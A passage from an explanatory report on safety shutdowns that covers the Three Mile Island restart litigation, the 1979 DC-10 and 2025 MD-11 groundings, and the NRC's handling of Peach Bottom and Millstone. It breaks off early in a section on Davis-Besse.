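People Against Nuclear Energy, a group made up mainly of nearby residents, argued that restarting Unit 1 would harm them even if it never had an accident. The group wanted the NRC to consider psychological harm and damage to the surrounding communities, and sued when the NRC refused. In 1982 a federal appeals court ruled in the group's favour, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, covered psychological health (*People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reprinted by OpenJurist).

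The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in April 1983. According to ELR's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), a law reporter's summary, the Court read the Act as protecting people by protecting the physical environment. An effect counts only if it has a reasonably close causal link to a change in that environment. The neighbours argued that the restart would create a risk of accident, and that their perception of this risk would cause them psychological harm. The Court thought this causal chain was too long, because a risk that has not materialised is not itself a change in the physical environment.

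The justices decided only that this Act did not require the NRC to take fear into account. They did not forbid the agency to do so, and they did not dismiss the neighbours' distress as imaginary. They also accepted that human health can include psychological health. Unit 1 stayed shut for another two and a half years on other grounds.

### INPO, the costs and the value of the pause

The utilities' main collective response was to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect plants, compares each plant with the best in the industry and circulates reports of equipment failures and mistakes. The reports were meant to prevent a repeat of the Davis-Besse problem, in which a warning from one plant had not reached the people running another. Utilities had a strong motive to police one another, since an accident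 at the worst-run plant could shut down or discredit the rest. INPO keeps its plant assessments confidential, which encourages candour but prevents the public from judging how strict it is.

The NRC's requirements after the accident applied to existing plants as well as new ones. Owners had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open, put an engineer on each shift to advise the operators, review the layout of control rooms and build emergency response centres. The changes were especially expensive at half-built plants, where a new requirement could mean tearing out finished work while interest on the construction loans mounted. These costs are hard to separate from the industry's other troubles. Utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for several years before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive.

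*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the accident led to increasingly stringent federal standards between 1979 and 1985, and American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the following decades. But most of the reactors that improved had been running throughout the licensing pause, which stopped only plants that had not yet started and were therefore no immediate danger. The pause itself probably improved safety in two smaller ways. It freed reviewers to work on operating reactors, and it let the NRC require changes at new plants before their cores became radioactive, when the work is easier and cheaper.

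Critics can fairly say that the pause mainly added delay for the few plants that were finished and waiting for licences, such as North Anna 2. The pause explains much less of the delay at plants that opened years late in the 1980s, since the NRC was issuing full-power licences again by August 1980. The owners of those plants had more reason to object to the new requirements, which kept changing during construction.

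## The DC-10 grounding of 1979 and the second grounding in 2025

American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, lost an engine as it took off from Chicago on 25 May 1979, eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. The plane crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The FAA at first let other DC-10s keep flying if they passed inspection, but on 6 June it suspended the type certificate for 37 days. In November 2025 an engine came off an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, and the FAA grounded both types.

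### How Flight 191 lost its engine and then its lift

American Airlines had to remove the pylons, which attach the engines to the wings, from its DC-10s to replace some bearings. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, told airlines to remove the engine first, then the pylon. American removed them together, supporting them with a forklift. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), this saved about 200 hours of labour per aircraft and reduced the number of pipes and cables to disconnect from 79 to 27.

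The engine and pylon together weighed about six tonnes, and a forklift could not position them precisely enough. The FAA's *American Airlines Flight 191, N110AA* explains that mechanics refastened the front of the pylon before the back, which let the assembly pivot until its rear end struck a fitting under the wing. The blow cracked a flange along the top of the pylon's rear bulkhead, a metal plate that helped hold the engine on. The crack grew from about 10 inches to about 13 over two months of flying. On 25 May the flange gave way just before the aircraft left the ground.

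The engine and pylon went over the top of the wing and cut hydraulic lines that held the slats in place. Slats are panels on the front of a wing that extend at low speed to give extra lift. When the lines lost pressure, the airflow pushed the outer slats on the left wing back in, while those on the right wing stayed out.

The pilots apparently thought they had an ordinary engine failure. They could not see the left engine or wing from the cockpit, and the airline's procedure was to climb at 153 knots, so they let the aircraft slow from 172. The left wing stalled (lost its lift) at 159 knots because its outer slats were in. It would have kept flying at 153 knots if they had been out. The aircraft rolled left and hit the ground 31 seconds after take-off.

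The stick shaker on Flight 191, a motor that shakes the pilot's control column when a stall is near, drew its power from the engine that had fallen off. So did the light that would have shown that the slats on the two wings did not match. McDonnell Douglas offered an optional second stick shaker for the other pilot, but American had not bought it, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site.

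The NTSB had 13 pilots fly the take-off in a simulator. Whenever they copied the crew's control movements, they lost control of the aircraft. Many pilots who recognised the start of the roll lowered the nose and recovered, though they knew in advance what would happen. When the stick shaker worked, pilots could use it to hold a safe speed and climb steadily. So the DC-10 had a pylon that maintenance could damage, which the FAA addressed first, and a warning system that could fail along with the engine.

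### Earlier cracks that the FAA did not hear about

Continental Airlines had independently adopted a similar forklift method, which cracked the same flange on two DC-10s, in December 1978 and February 1979. Both times, mechanics heard the metal break. The airline attributed the damage to maintenance error, repaired the aircraft and told neither the FAA nor McDonnell Douglas. Airlines needed FAA approval for the technical basis of major repairs but had wide discretion over what counted as major. An FAA team later concluded that these repairs were major. Continental's FAA inspector told the NTSB that the regulation gave no clear rules and that people had argued about it for years.

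The FAA could also have learned about the forklift from American, which had written the method into an engineering change order. But by 1977 the FAA's office in Tulsa, where American did the work, had asked the airline to send only the cover sheets of these orders, without the technical detail. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector there did not learn about the forklift until 30 May 1979, five days after the crash.

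McDonnell Douglas had known of American's plan since March 1977, when its field representative reported it. The representative told the NTSB that the company had advised American that it "would not encourage this procedure". The manufacturer had no power to forbid it. But in Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, American's vice-president, Donald Lloyd-Jones, insisted that two McDonnell Douglas representatives had watched the airline change its first pylon this way and that the company had never objected.

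If the FAA had learned of the two cracks at Continental, it could have issued an airworthiness directive banning the forklift method and ordered inspections of the aircraft on which airlines had used it. That would have been a much smaller step than grounding the whole fleet.

### Twelve days from the crash to the suspension

On 27 May investigators found a broken pylon bolt, and the NTSB urged the FAA to order inspections of the pylon attachments on every DC-10. The next day the FAA issued a directive giving US airlines until midnight Pacific time to check certain bolts and look for cracks in the rear bulkhead. The directive grounded any aircraft not checked by then.

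Those inspections revealed loose bolts, damaged fittings and other defects. On 29 May the FAA grounded the US DC-10 fleet until airlines had completed a more thorough inspection, which they then had to repeat at least every 100 flying hours or ten days. Airlines quickly finished the inspections and returned the aircraft to service. By 2 June the NTSB had linked a pattern of cracks to the forklift method, and on 4 June the FAA ordered another inspection of aircraft whose engines and pylons had been removed and reinstalled.

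The FAA now had a plausible case for letting the DC-10 fly. Two airlines had damaged their aircraft through bad maintenance, and inspectors could find the damage. The Airline Passengers Association, a Texas company that sold memberships and flight insurance to travellers, asked a federal court in Washington to ground the DC-10 until the FAA knew why the engine had come off. Judge George Hart refused. He thought the effect of a grounding on travellers would be "absolutely tremendous", according to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus, 2023), an official history of the FAA.

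On 5 June the association persuaded another judge, Aubrey Robinson, to order the FAA to ground the aircraft that night. He reasoned that passengers could suffer irreparable harm, while "all the airlines lose is money". The FAA's lawyers asked for time to show that the agency had acted prudently, and at about 9.30 that evening Robinson postponed his order until a hearing the next day.

About an hour and a half later, FAA officials learned that American's mechanics had found cracks in the rear bulkheads of two more DC-10s. Both aircraft had passed inspection, and the airline had apparently not used a forklift on either. If so, the inspections could miss cracks and the forklift did not explain all of them. FAA spokesman Jerome Doolittle said they were finding cracks "for reasons we don't understand".

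Officials telephoned the FAA's Administrator, Langhorne Bond, who was in London on his way to the Paris Air Show. He agreed that they had to ground the fleet. FAA lawyers spent the rest of the night wording the order because, as Doolittle put it, nobody had stopped a fleet of this size before and the agency wanted to be sure no court would overturn it. At 3:48 a.m. Los Angeles time, an FAA official handed the order to McDonnell Douglas's president, John Brizendine.

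The order said that the DC-10 "may not be of proper design" for safe operation and might not meet the minimum standards for a type certificate. It cited the cracks and an early result from an FAA audit suggesting that the pylon might not comply with metal fatigue rules. Bond told reporters that the new cracks had moved him from a "high likelihood of no risk" to a "sufficient likelihood of risk", but neither he nor the order claimed that the design was unsafe.

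The May directives had told airlines what to inspect, and an aircraft that passed could fly. Under the suspension, no American DC-10 could fly until the Administrator found that the design met the certification rules. This put the burden of proof back roughly where it had been before the FAA first approved the aircraft in 1971.

When the FAA reviewed the maintenance records, it concluded that maintenance had also caused the cracks that changed Bond's mind, according to Judge Robb (1981) in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond*. That weakens the case against the design, but it doesn't make the suspension a mistake, because the inspections had passed two cracked aircraft, and a United Airlines DC-10 had a cracked pylon part that bad maintenance apparently did not explain.

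When asked on 6 June why he had taken so long, Bond replied that the FAA had acted on the facts it had each day and that he could not act on speculation. That is a fair answer about the design, since nobody had evidence against it in May, but it is less convincing about the inspections. On 29 May the FAA did not know why the engine had come off, so it could not be confident that airlines were looking for the right damage.

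### Pressure on Bond and the cost of the halt

Many people already distrusted the FAA's handling of the DC-10. A cargo door had blown off during a certification test in 1970, and another came open over Windsor, Ontario, in 1972. After the second incident, the FAA made what Time calls "a gentleman's agreement" that McDonnell Douglas would fix the door in its own time, instead of issuing a directive. In March 1974 the door blew out near Paris on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not yet received the final modification, and all 346 people on board died. The FAA made the changes compulsory only after that crash.

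In 1979 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wanted the DC-10 to stay grounded, and the pilots' union demanded a re-examination of the whole aircraft. At a House hearing on 11 June, Representative Robert Walker accused Bond of putting unsafe aircraft back into the air, and the subcommittee's chairman, John Burton, complained of "yo-yo-like actions" that had reduced public confidence in the industry. But newspapers across the country accused the FAA of overreacting, according to Kraus, and one reporter predicted that the grounding would earn Bond the industry's "undying enmity".

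McDonnell Douglas called the order "extreme and unwarranted". It argued that the defects had appeared only on the shorter-range Series 10, so the FAA had no reason to ground the long-range Series 30 and 40. But the pylons on all three were almost identical. On 15 June the company appealed to the NTSB, claiming that the evidence did not support the order. An administrative law judge opened the hearing on 2 July, and the NTSB's members halted it during the lunch break. The appeal became moot when the FAA lifted the suspension eleven days later, so nobody ruled on whether "may not" was enough to ground the fleet.

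The halt affected 138 DC-10s in the United States and 132 elsewhere, which together normally carried 60,000 passengers a day. Time magazine estimated that the airlines lost about $5 million a day. At that rate, the 37-day grounding would have cost them $185 million, but the actual loss was probably lower because European airlines resumed flying their DC-10s in June.

### What the inspections found

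The NTSB counted nine DC-10s with fractured flanges, including the one that crashed and two that Continental had already repaired. All nine belonged to American or Continental, the only airlines that used the forklift method. The longest crack on American's other aircraft was about 6 inches. Flying had begun to lengthen the crack on only one of them, by about three hundredths of an inch at each end. Tests showed that a flange with a 6-inch crack could still carry the loads the rules required, so these aircraft were probably not about to lose an engine. But they could not safely go on flying unrepaired, because the crack would have kept growing in service.

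The crashed aircraft was also the only one of the nine with a shim, a thin metal spacer, on top of the flange. The NTSB tested whether the shim explained the aircraft's longer crack. The shim could have bent the flange by at most about a quarter of what was needed to start a crack, so it could not have caused the damage by itself.

More than a thousand people, including McDonnell Douglas engineers and airline staff, took part in an FAA review of the DC-10's design. They found gaps in McDonnell Douglas's fail-safe analysis, which is supposed to show that if one part breaks, others can carry its load. The analysis of the rear bulkhead had not considered failure of the thrust link, which transmits the engine's push to the wing. The company had also not updated the analysis when it fitted heavier engines in 1976, and some pylons from its California factory did not match the approved design.

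The company filled the gaps with new tests. With the thrust link disconnected, the rear bulkhead took 75 per cent of the engine's thrust, which an undamaged bulkhead could bear. The head of the FAA's aircraft engineering division told the NTSB that the review had found a deficiency in the data on file but not in the pylon's design. The doubt Bond expressed in his order was reasonable because McDonnell Douglas had not shown everything the rules required, even though the undamaged pylon proved strong enough.

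A separate FAA team on maintenance was more critical of the pylon, concluding that its design made sound maintenance and inspection difficult. The NTSB later listed the pylon's vulnerability to maintenance damage among the factors that contributed to the crash.

### The restart on 13 July

The FAA restored the type certificate on 13 July and issued new directives the same day. Before flying again, each DC-10 needed a detailed pylon inspection and a check of the cables and pulleys that moved its slats. Airlines had to repeat parts of the pylon inspection at intervals from 100 to 3,000 flying hours, and to inspect again after a hard landing or severe turbulence. They had to replace damaged bulkheads, including any that they had already repaired. From then on, a DC-10 became unairworthy if anyone installed its engine and pylon as a single unit.

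The directives also dealt with the warnings that had failed on Flight 191. Before the next flight, airlines had to change the stall warning system so that it received the slat positions from both wings. The FAA did not propose a second stick shaker until 30 July, and it required one in January 1980. According to The Air Current, it required locks to stop the slats retracting only in 1982, after two more incidents involving failed DC-10 engines.

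The DC-10 returned to service in July, five months before the NTSB adopted its final report. By then the FAA knew how the flange had cracked, how to find similar cracks and why the pilots had received no warning, which was enough to set conditions without a complete account of the crash. But the FAA accepted the remaining risk that the slats could still retract if an aircraft lost hydraulic pressure.

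In June 1980 an outside panel led by George Low, a former NASA official, reported on how the FAA certified aircraft. The panel found that the agency relied increasingly on manufacturers as designs became more complex, and that its staff had fallen behind the industry in technical knowledge. It still supported delegating work to manufacturers and wanted the FAA to concentrate on reviewing fundamental design concepts. Panel member Maynard Pennell, a retired Boeing executive, said that McDonnell Douglas had met the letter of the regulations but had not built as safe an aircraft as it could have.

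### The ban on foreign DC-10s

On 6 June the FAA also barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace, with exceptions for aircraft already on their way or leaving empty. Foreign authorities and airlines had mostly grounded their own DC-10s after the American suspension, but for less time than the United States did.

On 15 June, European regulators and airlines agreed on a special inspection and maintenance programme. Representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines approved it in Zurich three days later, with FAA staff observing. On 19 June the British regulator let British DC-10s fly again under the programme, and other European countries did the same with theirs. The United States allowed these aircraft to fly over its territory but not to land. At a meeting in Paris on 25 June, European officials asked it to lift the ban, and it refused.

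British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and the Swiss charter airline Balair challenged the ban in a federal appeals court. They relied on Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international aviation. Article 33 requires each country to recognise the airworthiness certificates that other countries issue to their own aircraft, if those countries apply at least the minimum international standards.

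The court ruled for the airlines in 1981. The FAA had never claimed that the European governments fell below the minimum standards, and Robb wrote that the government "must grasp that nettle" if it wanted to rely on such a failure. He also rejected the government's argument from Article 9 of the treaty, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency. Robb read that article as covering dangers on the ground that affect all aircraft, not doubts about one type.

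The government also argued that foreign certificates depended on the American type certificate, so suspending the American one undermined the rest. The court did not decide whether that could ever be a valid reason. It found no evidence that the European certificates depended solely on the American one, and the British regulator had demanded extra proof about fatigue and fail-safe design before reissuing its own certificate.

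By then the ban had been over for two years. The court heard the case anyway because the FAA still claimed the power to impose another, which would probably also end before a court could rule on it. Under the decision, the FAA could ground American aircraft on a suspicion about their design, but needed a different reason to exclude foreign ones.

The Europeans' early return also raises the question of whether the last three and a half weeks of the American halt achieved anything. The pylon inspections that the FAA required in July resembled what the Europeans had started doing in June, and on 19 June the FAA had told the British that the engine and pylon assembly was its only area of concern. The best argument for the extra time is the changes to the stall warning, which came out of the FAA's later work and would help a crew that lost an engine for any reason.

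### The MD-11 and DC-10 in 2025 and 2026

McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11 from the DC-10, and Boeing became responsible for both when the companies merged in 1997. In November 2025 an engine and its pylon came off an MD-11 freighter, UPS Flight 2976, as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground and injured 23 others.

UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s voluntarily. Within days the FAA grounded the MD-11 with an emergency airworthiness directive, and it soon grounded the DC-10 too. The FAA did this before investigators had found the cause, whereas in 1979 it had let aircraft fly between inspections during the investigation. It also used a directive this time instead of suspending the type certificates. The decision was easier because these were now old aircraft that mostly carried cargo. The grounding lasted into 2026,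 much longer than the 37 days in 1979, and UPS retired its MD-11s.

The failed part was again at the back of the pylon, but this time investigators focused on a bearing. If the steel bearing and its metal sheath fail, they can break the lugs that hold the engine to the wing. Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at NTSB hearings in May 2026 that they had not understood this before the crash, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), an Associated Press report. The bearing sits so deep in the structure that mechanics can hardly see damage without removing the engine.

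Boeing had known for years that these bearings could fail. It developed a more thorough inspection and put it in the maintenance manual, but never added it to the federally approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory. It also told airlines that a failed bearing would not endanger a flight and that the existing inspections were sufficient. UPS says it relied on that advice when it decided not to adopt the new inspection. The contractor that maintained its aircraft says UPS asked mechanics to check only for corrosion.

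Boeing persuaded the FAA to lengthen the interval between required inspections from 19,900 take-offs and landings to 29,260, so that airlines could do more of their major maintenance at once. When it asked, Boeing had already received reports of seven flawed bearings. NTSB documents also revealed flaws in one of Boeing's safety analyses, according to Aviation Week's podcast *MD-11 Crash* (2026).

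Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for both the NTSB and the FAA, thinks Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance contractor all contributed to the crash. As of July 2026, the NTSB was expected to publish its final report in late 2026 or early 2027.

Before the 1979 Chicago crash, Continental had not told the manufacturer or the FAA about its cracked flanges, so neither could connect the cases. Boeing received the reports about the bearings but misjudged how dangerous the failures were. Better reporting might therefore have prevented the Chicago crash, but preventing the Louisville crash would also have required someone to question Boeing's analysis.

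## 1987–1999: Peach Bottom, Millstone and shutdowns for bad management

At Peach Bottom and Millstone, the NRC objected to how the companies were running their reactors. Neither shutdown followed an accident. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators were sleeping in the control room. At Millstone in Connecticut, the owner stopped three reactors in 1995 and 1996, and the NRC kept them shut because nobody could show that they still matched the designs it had licensed.

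### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office heard that people had seen operators asleep in the control room at Peach Bottom. Seven days later the agency ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours and to keep Unit 2, already down for refuelling, shut. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that for at least five months, mostly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., control-room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties. At least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Another time, several operators were playing video games.

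Removing the operators who slept on duty would not have satisfied the NRC, because it had also concluded that managers at every level of the plant knew or should have known about it. The NRC said it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. It had kept Three Mile Island Unit 1 shut for much the same reason.

The NRC issued the order only a week after the tip, but it had received earlier warnings. One of its inspectors saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, 21 months before the order, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). A year later the agency criticised complacency among the operators, proposed a fine and wrote to the company's chairman.

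The order required a detailed plan before either unit could restart. In its first plan, in August 1987, Philadelphia Electric blamed poor leadership at the plant, a failure to train enough new operators, slow reactions at head office and a culture left over from coal and oil plants and from the years before Three Mile Island. The NRC put the plan aside in October because the company had not addressed its inability to find its own problems or shown how its proposed actions would fix the causes it listed.

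The company then reorganised its nuclear staff from the plant up to head office. Its revised plan included a nuclear committee of the board of directors, quality inspectors on each shift and new rules on overtime and discipline. The NRC accepted the plan in October 1988, and in April 1989 the commissioners voted to allow the plant to restart. Unit 2 started up that May and Unit 3 in December.

The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. The agency also decided to fine 33 present and former operators $500 to $1,000 each. It had never fined individual operators before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

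The GAO reviewed the restart in 1989 and summarized its conclusion in the report's title, *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*. The NRC responded in March 1990 with written guidelines for approving a restart, which it later used at Millstone. The guidelines did not cover when to shut down a badly run plant.

### George Galatis and the spent-fuel pool

When a reactor is refueled, workers move used fuel into a pool of water, which must carry away the heat the fuel still gives off. At Millstone 1, the owner, Northeast Utilities, routinely moved the entire core into the pool. It also began some transfers before the fuel had cooled for as long as the plant's safety analysis assumed. Both practices increased the load on the pool's cooling system.

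George Galatis, an engineer at the company, began working on Millstone 1 in March 1992. According to *Nuclear Warriors*, Time's 1996 cover story about him, he took the pool's problems to the director of nuclear licensing the following January and asked for an outside consultant. On 21 August 1995 he and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC. They alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years, and asked the NRC to refuse the company's request for a licence amendment on refuelling.

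The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency, found that its regional staff had known about the full-core transfers. The NRC's chairman reported this finding to Senator Joseph Lieberman in a November 1995 letter. Headquarters staff had missed several chances to notice the problem. The inspector general's report, *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate*, came out that December.

The NRC later concluded that safety margins had always been preserved during the transfers, but that the company had shown "careless disregard" and had twice given it incomplete and inaccurate information. Galatis's complaint mattered mainly because it led the NRC to compare the reactors with their licensing documents.

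Other employees had good reason to keep quiet. Time reported that two dozen people at Millstone claimed the company had fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns. The NRC had fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against such employees, and a 1996 NRC review found that Millstone had not tolerated dissenting views for at least several years. This was a safety problem because NRC inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a plant and depend on its staff to report the rest.

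### How the NRC kept Millstone shut

The utility shut down all three Millstone reactors without an order from the NRC. *Millstone Restart Review Process* (Taylor, 1997), a paper by the head of the NRC's staff, gives the date and reason for each shutdown. Unit 1 stopped on 4 November 1995 for a planned refuelling. Unit 2 stopped on 20 February 1996, after the utility realised that debris might clog valves in the emergency cooling system. Unit 3 stopped on 30 March, when the utility found that valves meant to seal the reactor's containment building did not meet NRC requirements.

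The NRC then made each restart harder. In a letter of 13 December 1995, it required the company to explain, before restarting Unit 1, how it would keep to its licence. Similar letters followed for the other two units in March and April 1996. In January 1996 the agency also put Millstone on its watch list of troubled plants, which senior managers reviewed twice a year. Millstone started in Category 2, which meant closer attention. In June the NRC moved it to Category 3, the most serious category, for plants that had to stay shut until the commissioners authorised a restart.

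By then the NRC's concern had spread from the fuel pool to the design basis, which sets out the functions a plant's equipment must perform and the limits it must stay within. The NRC presumes that a reactor is safe if it operates as designed. That presumption fails if the owner has changed the plant without checking the effects, or never built it to match the drawings.

Inspectors found faults at Millstone Units 1 and 2, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997). Pipes returning water to Unit 1's fuel pool should have had small holes to stop water siphoning out, but the company left the holes out of its work instructions in 1978 and again in 1988, and didn't notice until August 1995. At Unit 2, calculations meant to show that a modified cooling-water tank could survive an earthquake used the wrong bolt sizes and omitted some earthquake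 loads. The installation also relied on ropes and hoists that were not in the approved design.

An auditor working for the state of Connecticut traced the decline to the late 1980s, when managers expecting tougher competition cut costs by deferring maintenance. The company eventually needed several hundred million dollars' worth of repairs.

### The restart conditions

An order of 14 August 1996 required the company to hire outside engineers to check its corrections. The company had agreed to this, but the order made it binding. Critics objected that a contractor chosen and paid by the utility, and dependent on the nuclear industry for work, might go easy on it. The NRC tried to limit that risk in several ways:

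- It had to approve the contractor and its audit plan.
- Individual reviewers could not have worked on the unit before or hold a financial interest in the company.
- The contractor had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time.
- At Unit 3, the contractor would examine four systems in depth, and the NRC would choose them. A Connecticut advisory council could suggest one or two, which made it harder for the company to guess where to tidy up.

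The NRC's order of 24 October 1996 required the company to do two things before any restart. It had to submit a plan for handling safety concerns and protecting the employees who raised them, and hire an independent organisation to oversee the plan.

This condition was more workable than the inquiry into the honesty of Three Mile Island's owner, which had invited open-ended argument about the past. The oversight also continued after Unit 3 became the first reactor to restart. In January 1999, the NRC's staff proposed ending the oversight, in Travers (1999), *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*. Commissioner Merrifield agreed, mainly because the company had done what the order required and the staff had objective evidence of improvement.

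At a public meeting in December 1996, Northeast Utilities admitted all the violations under discussion and blamed ineffective leadership. A nuclear industry veteran it had hired to run the recovery told the NRC that Millstone was as close to dysfunctional as any organisation he had seen.

| Reactor | How it stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom 2 | Already refuelling; NRC order of 31 March 1987 kept it shut | 22 May 1989 |
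| Peach Bottom 3 | NRC order of 31 March 1987 | 11 December 1989 |
| Millstone 1 | Owner, 4 November 1995 | Never |
| Millstone 2 | Owner, 20 February 1996 | 11 May 1999 |
| Millstone 3 | Owner, 30 March 1996 | 1 July 1998 |

The owner closed Millstone 1 for good rather than pay for all the repairs it needed. In December 1997 the NRC proposed fines of $2.1 million for Millstone and said they might have been higher without the long shutdown. The agency estimated that an idle reactor cost its owner between $249,000 and $310,000 a day, so the fines equalled about a week's outage at one unit. The NRC had delayed its penalties partly to coordinate with federal prosecutors, who were considering criminal charges.

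### The search for similar problems elsewhere

In October 1996 the NRC required the owners of all other reactors to explain, under oath, how they made sure their plants matched their designs. It also sent inspection teams that included engineers from firms that design nuclear plants. At Donald C. Cook in Michigan, one team found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two decades. If a small pipe broke, the emergency pumps would draw first on storage tanks and then on water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. But walls inside the building could hold back much of that water, so the tanks might run dry before enough reached the pumps, and the core could then melt.

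Cook's owner shut both reactors in September 1997 and fixed the flaw by drilling holes low in the walls, though other problems kept the plant closed until 2000. In *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant* (2018), David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the UCS and a frequent critic of the NRC, praises the agency for widening its inquiry step by step instead of ignoring other plants or closing them all on suspicion. The official in charge of the inspections told Lochbaum that a senior NRC manager had yelled at him, "We didn't send teams out there to find safety problems!"

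### Why the NRC waited

In 1993, workers at Millstone 2 tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix a leaking valve without shutting down the reactor. They made the leak worse and had to shut down anyway. The NRC's senior inspector at the site had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no regulatory basis for one. The agency's former operations chief later said he would have ordered an immediate shutdown had he known. The NRC proposed a fine of $237,500, less than it estimated a one-day outage would cost, so the company had little financial reason to stop sooner.

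The incident appears in the GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), which also examined Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska. At all three plants, the GAO found, the NRC had known about serious problems for years and had forced the owners to fix them only after the owners shut down. Some inspectors, past and present, told the GAO that they found it hard to judge whether a plant was safe, and that their instructions on ordering a shutdown left some situations out. (The GAO also called Peach Bottom the only operating plant that the NRC had ever ordered to shut down, which overlooks the orders of March 1979.)

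The watch list was supposed to give early warning, but the NRC had no precise criteria for putting a plant on it. Managers began discussing Millstone 2 in 1991 but did not list it until 1996. They listed Salem in January 1997, more than 18 months after both its reactors had shut down, and never listed Cooper. A consultant found ten unlisted plants with safety records similar to those of plants on the list.

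The NRC's inspector general gave another explanation for the delay at Millstone. Managers there would announce a "grandiose" plan or a reorganisation, and the NRC would wait a year or two to see whether it worked. Some things would improve, which weakened the case for tougher action, and then the old problems would return.

The NRC replied that the problems were not serious enough to shut down a running plant, because reactors have several layers of protection. But it considered many of the same problems serious enough to keep a plant shut. Of the 43 technical issues that Salem had to resolve before restart, the agency had known about 38 while the reactors were running.

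The difference comes from the burden of proof rather than cost, since an idle reactor loses about as much money per day whoever shut it down. While a plant was running, NRC managers looked for a single violation that would justify a shutdown, so dozens of lesser problems might never lead to one. Once the plant had stopped, the owner had to show that it was ready to run. The NRC's position is defensible for any single fault, but the agency had no rule for deciding when many faults together made a plant unsafe.

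In *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, Lochbaum (2006) counted 51 outages of a year or more since 1966, at 41 of the 130 power reactors licensed in the United States. He attributed 36 of them to a general decline in safety that took at least a year to fix, 11 to the repair or replacement of large components, and four to damage from an accident or similar event. He counted only reactors that restarted, which excludes Millstone 1. The length of an outage is only a rough measure of danger, because lawsuits and hearings also prolonged some outages, as at Three Mile Island.

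### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC proposed replacing the watch list with the Reactor Oversight Process in January 1999 and introduced the new system on 1 April 2000. It uses published thresholds to grade inspection findings and performance measures, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, by colour from green to red. A published table shows how the NRC will respond as bad results accumulate, from routine inspections up to a shutdown.

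This answered much of the GAO's complaint about unclear criteria. Owners could see in advance what would bring more scrutiny, and the public could see whether the NRC was following its own rules. But the GAO had also wanted inspectors to assess how competent a plant's managers were. The NRC agreed that management mattered but thought it hard to judge, and under the new process it mostly looks for the effects of management in equipment and operations. Those effects can take years to appear, and inspectors can miss them, as they did at Davis-Besse within two years of the change.

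In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest revision of the Reactor Oversight Process since it began, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Together with other recent and proposed changes, the revision cuts routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites better plant performance, new technology, a 2024 law and Executive Order 14300 as reasons for the cut. One commissioner who approved changes to the inspections warned in a vote sheet that "the devil will be in the details".

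In June the NRC added numerical thresholds for deciding early whether a problem is more than minor. Morgan Lewis expects the thresholds to affect how quickly lower-risk issues drop out of review (*NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

For 2025 the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. These ratings support the case for fewer inspections, but good ratings depend partly on how hard inspectors look. By Lochbaum's count, the NRC recorded less than one violation every two weeks at Cook in the three years before it shut down, and nearly one every other day in the first few months afterwards. Most of these later violations had existed for years.

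The cuts also affect the inspection most relevant to Millstone, the one that tests whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, describes a smaller version in which two inspectors instead of four cover one area instead of four, once every three years.

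## 2001–2002: the shutdown order that was not issued at Davis-Besse

In November 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio because tubes in the reactor's lid had probably cracked. They dropped the order when the owner, FirstEnergy, offered to shut the plant down in February, seven weeks after the NRC's deadline. Workers then inspected the lid and found the cracks and an unexpected hole the size of a pineapple.

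### Cracked nozzles and boric acid

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor, called the vessel head, was carbon steel about six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it and guided the control rods that shut the reactor down. The water below contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it leaks.

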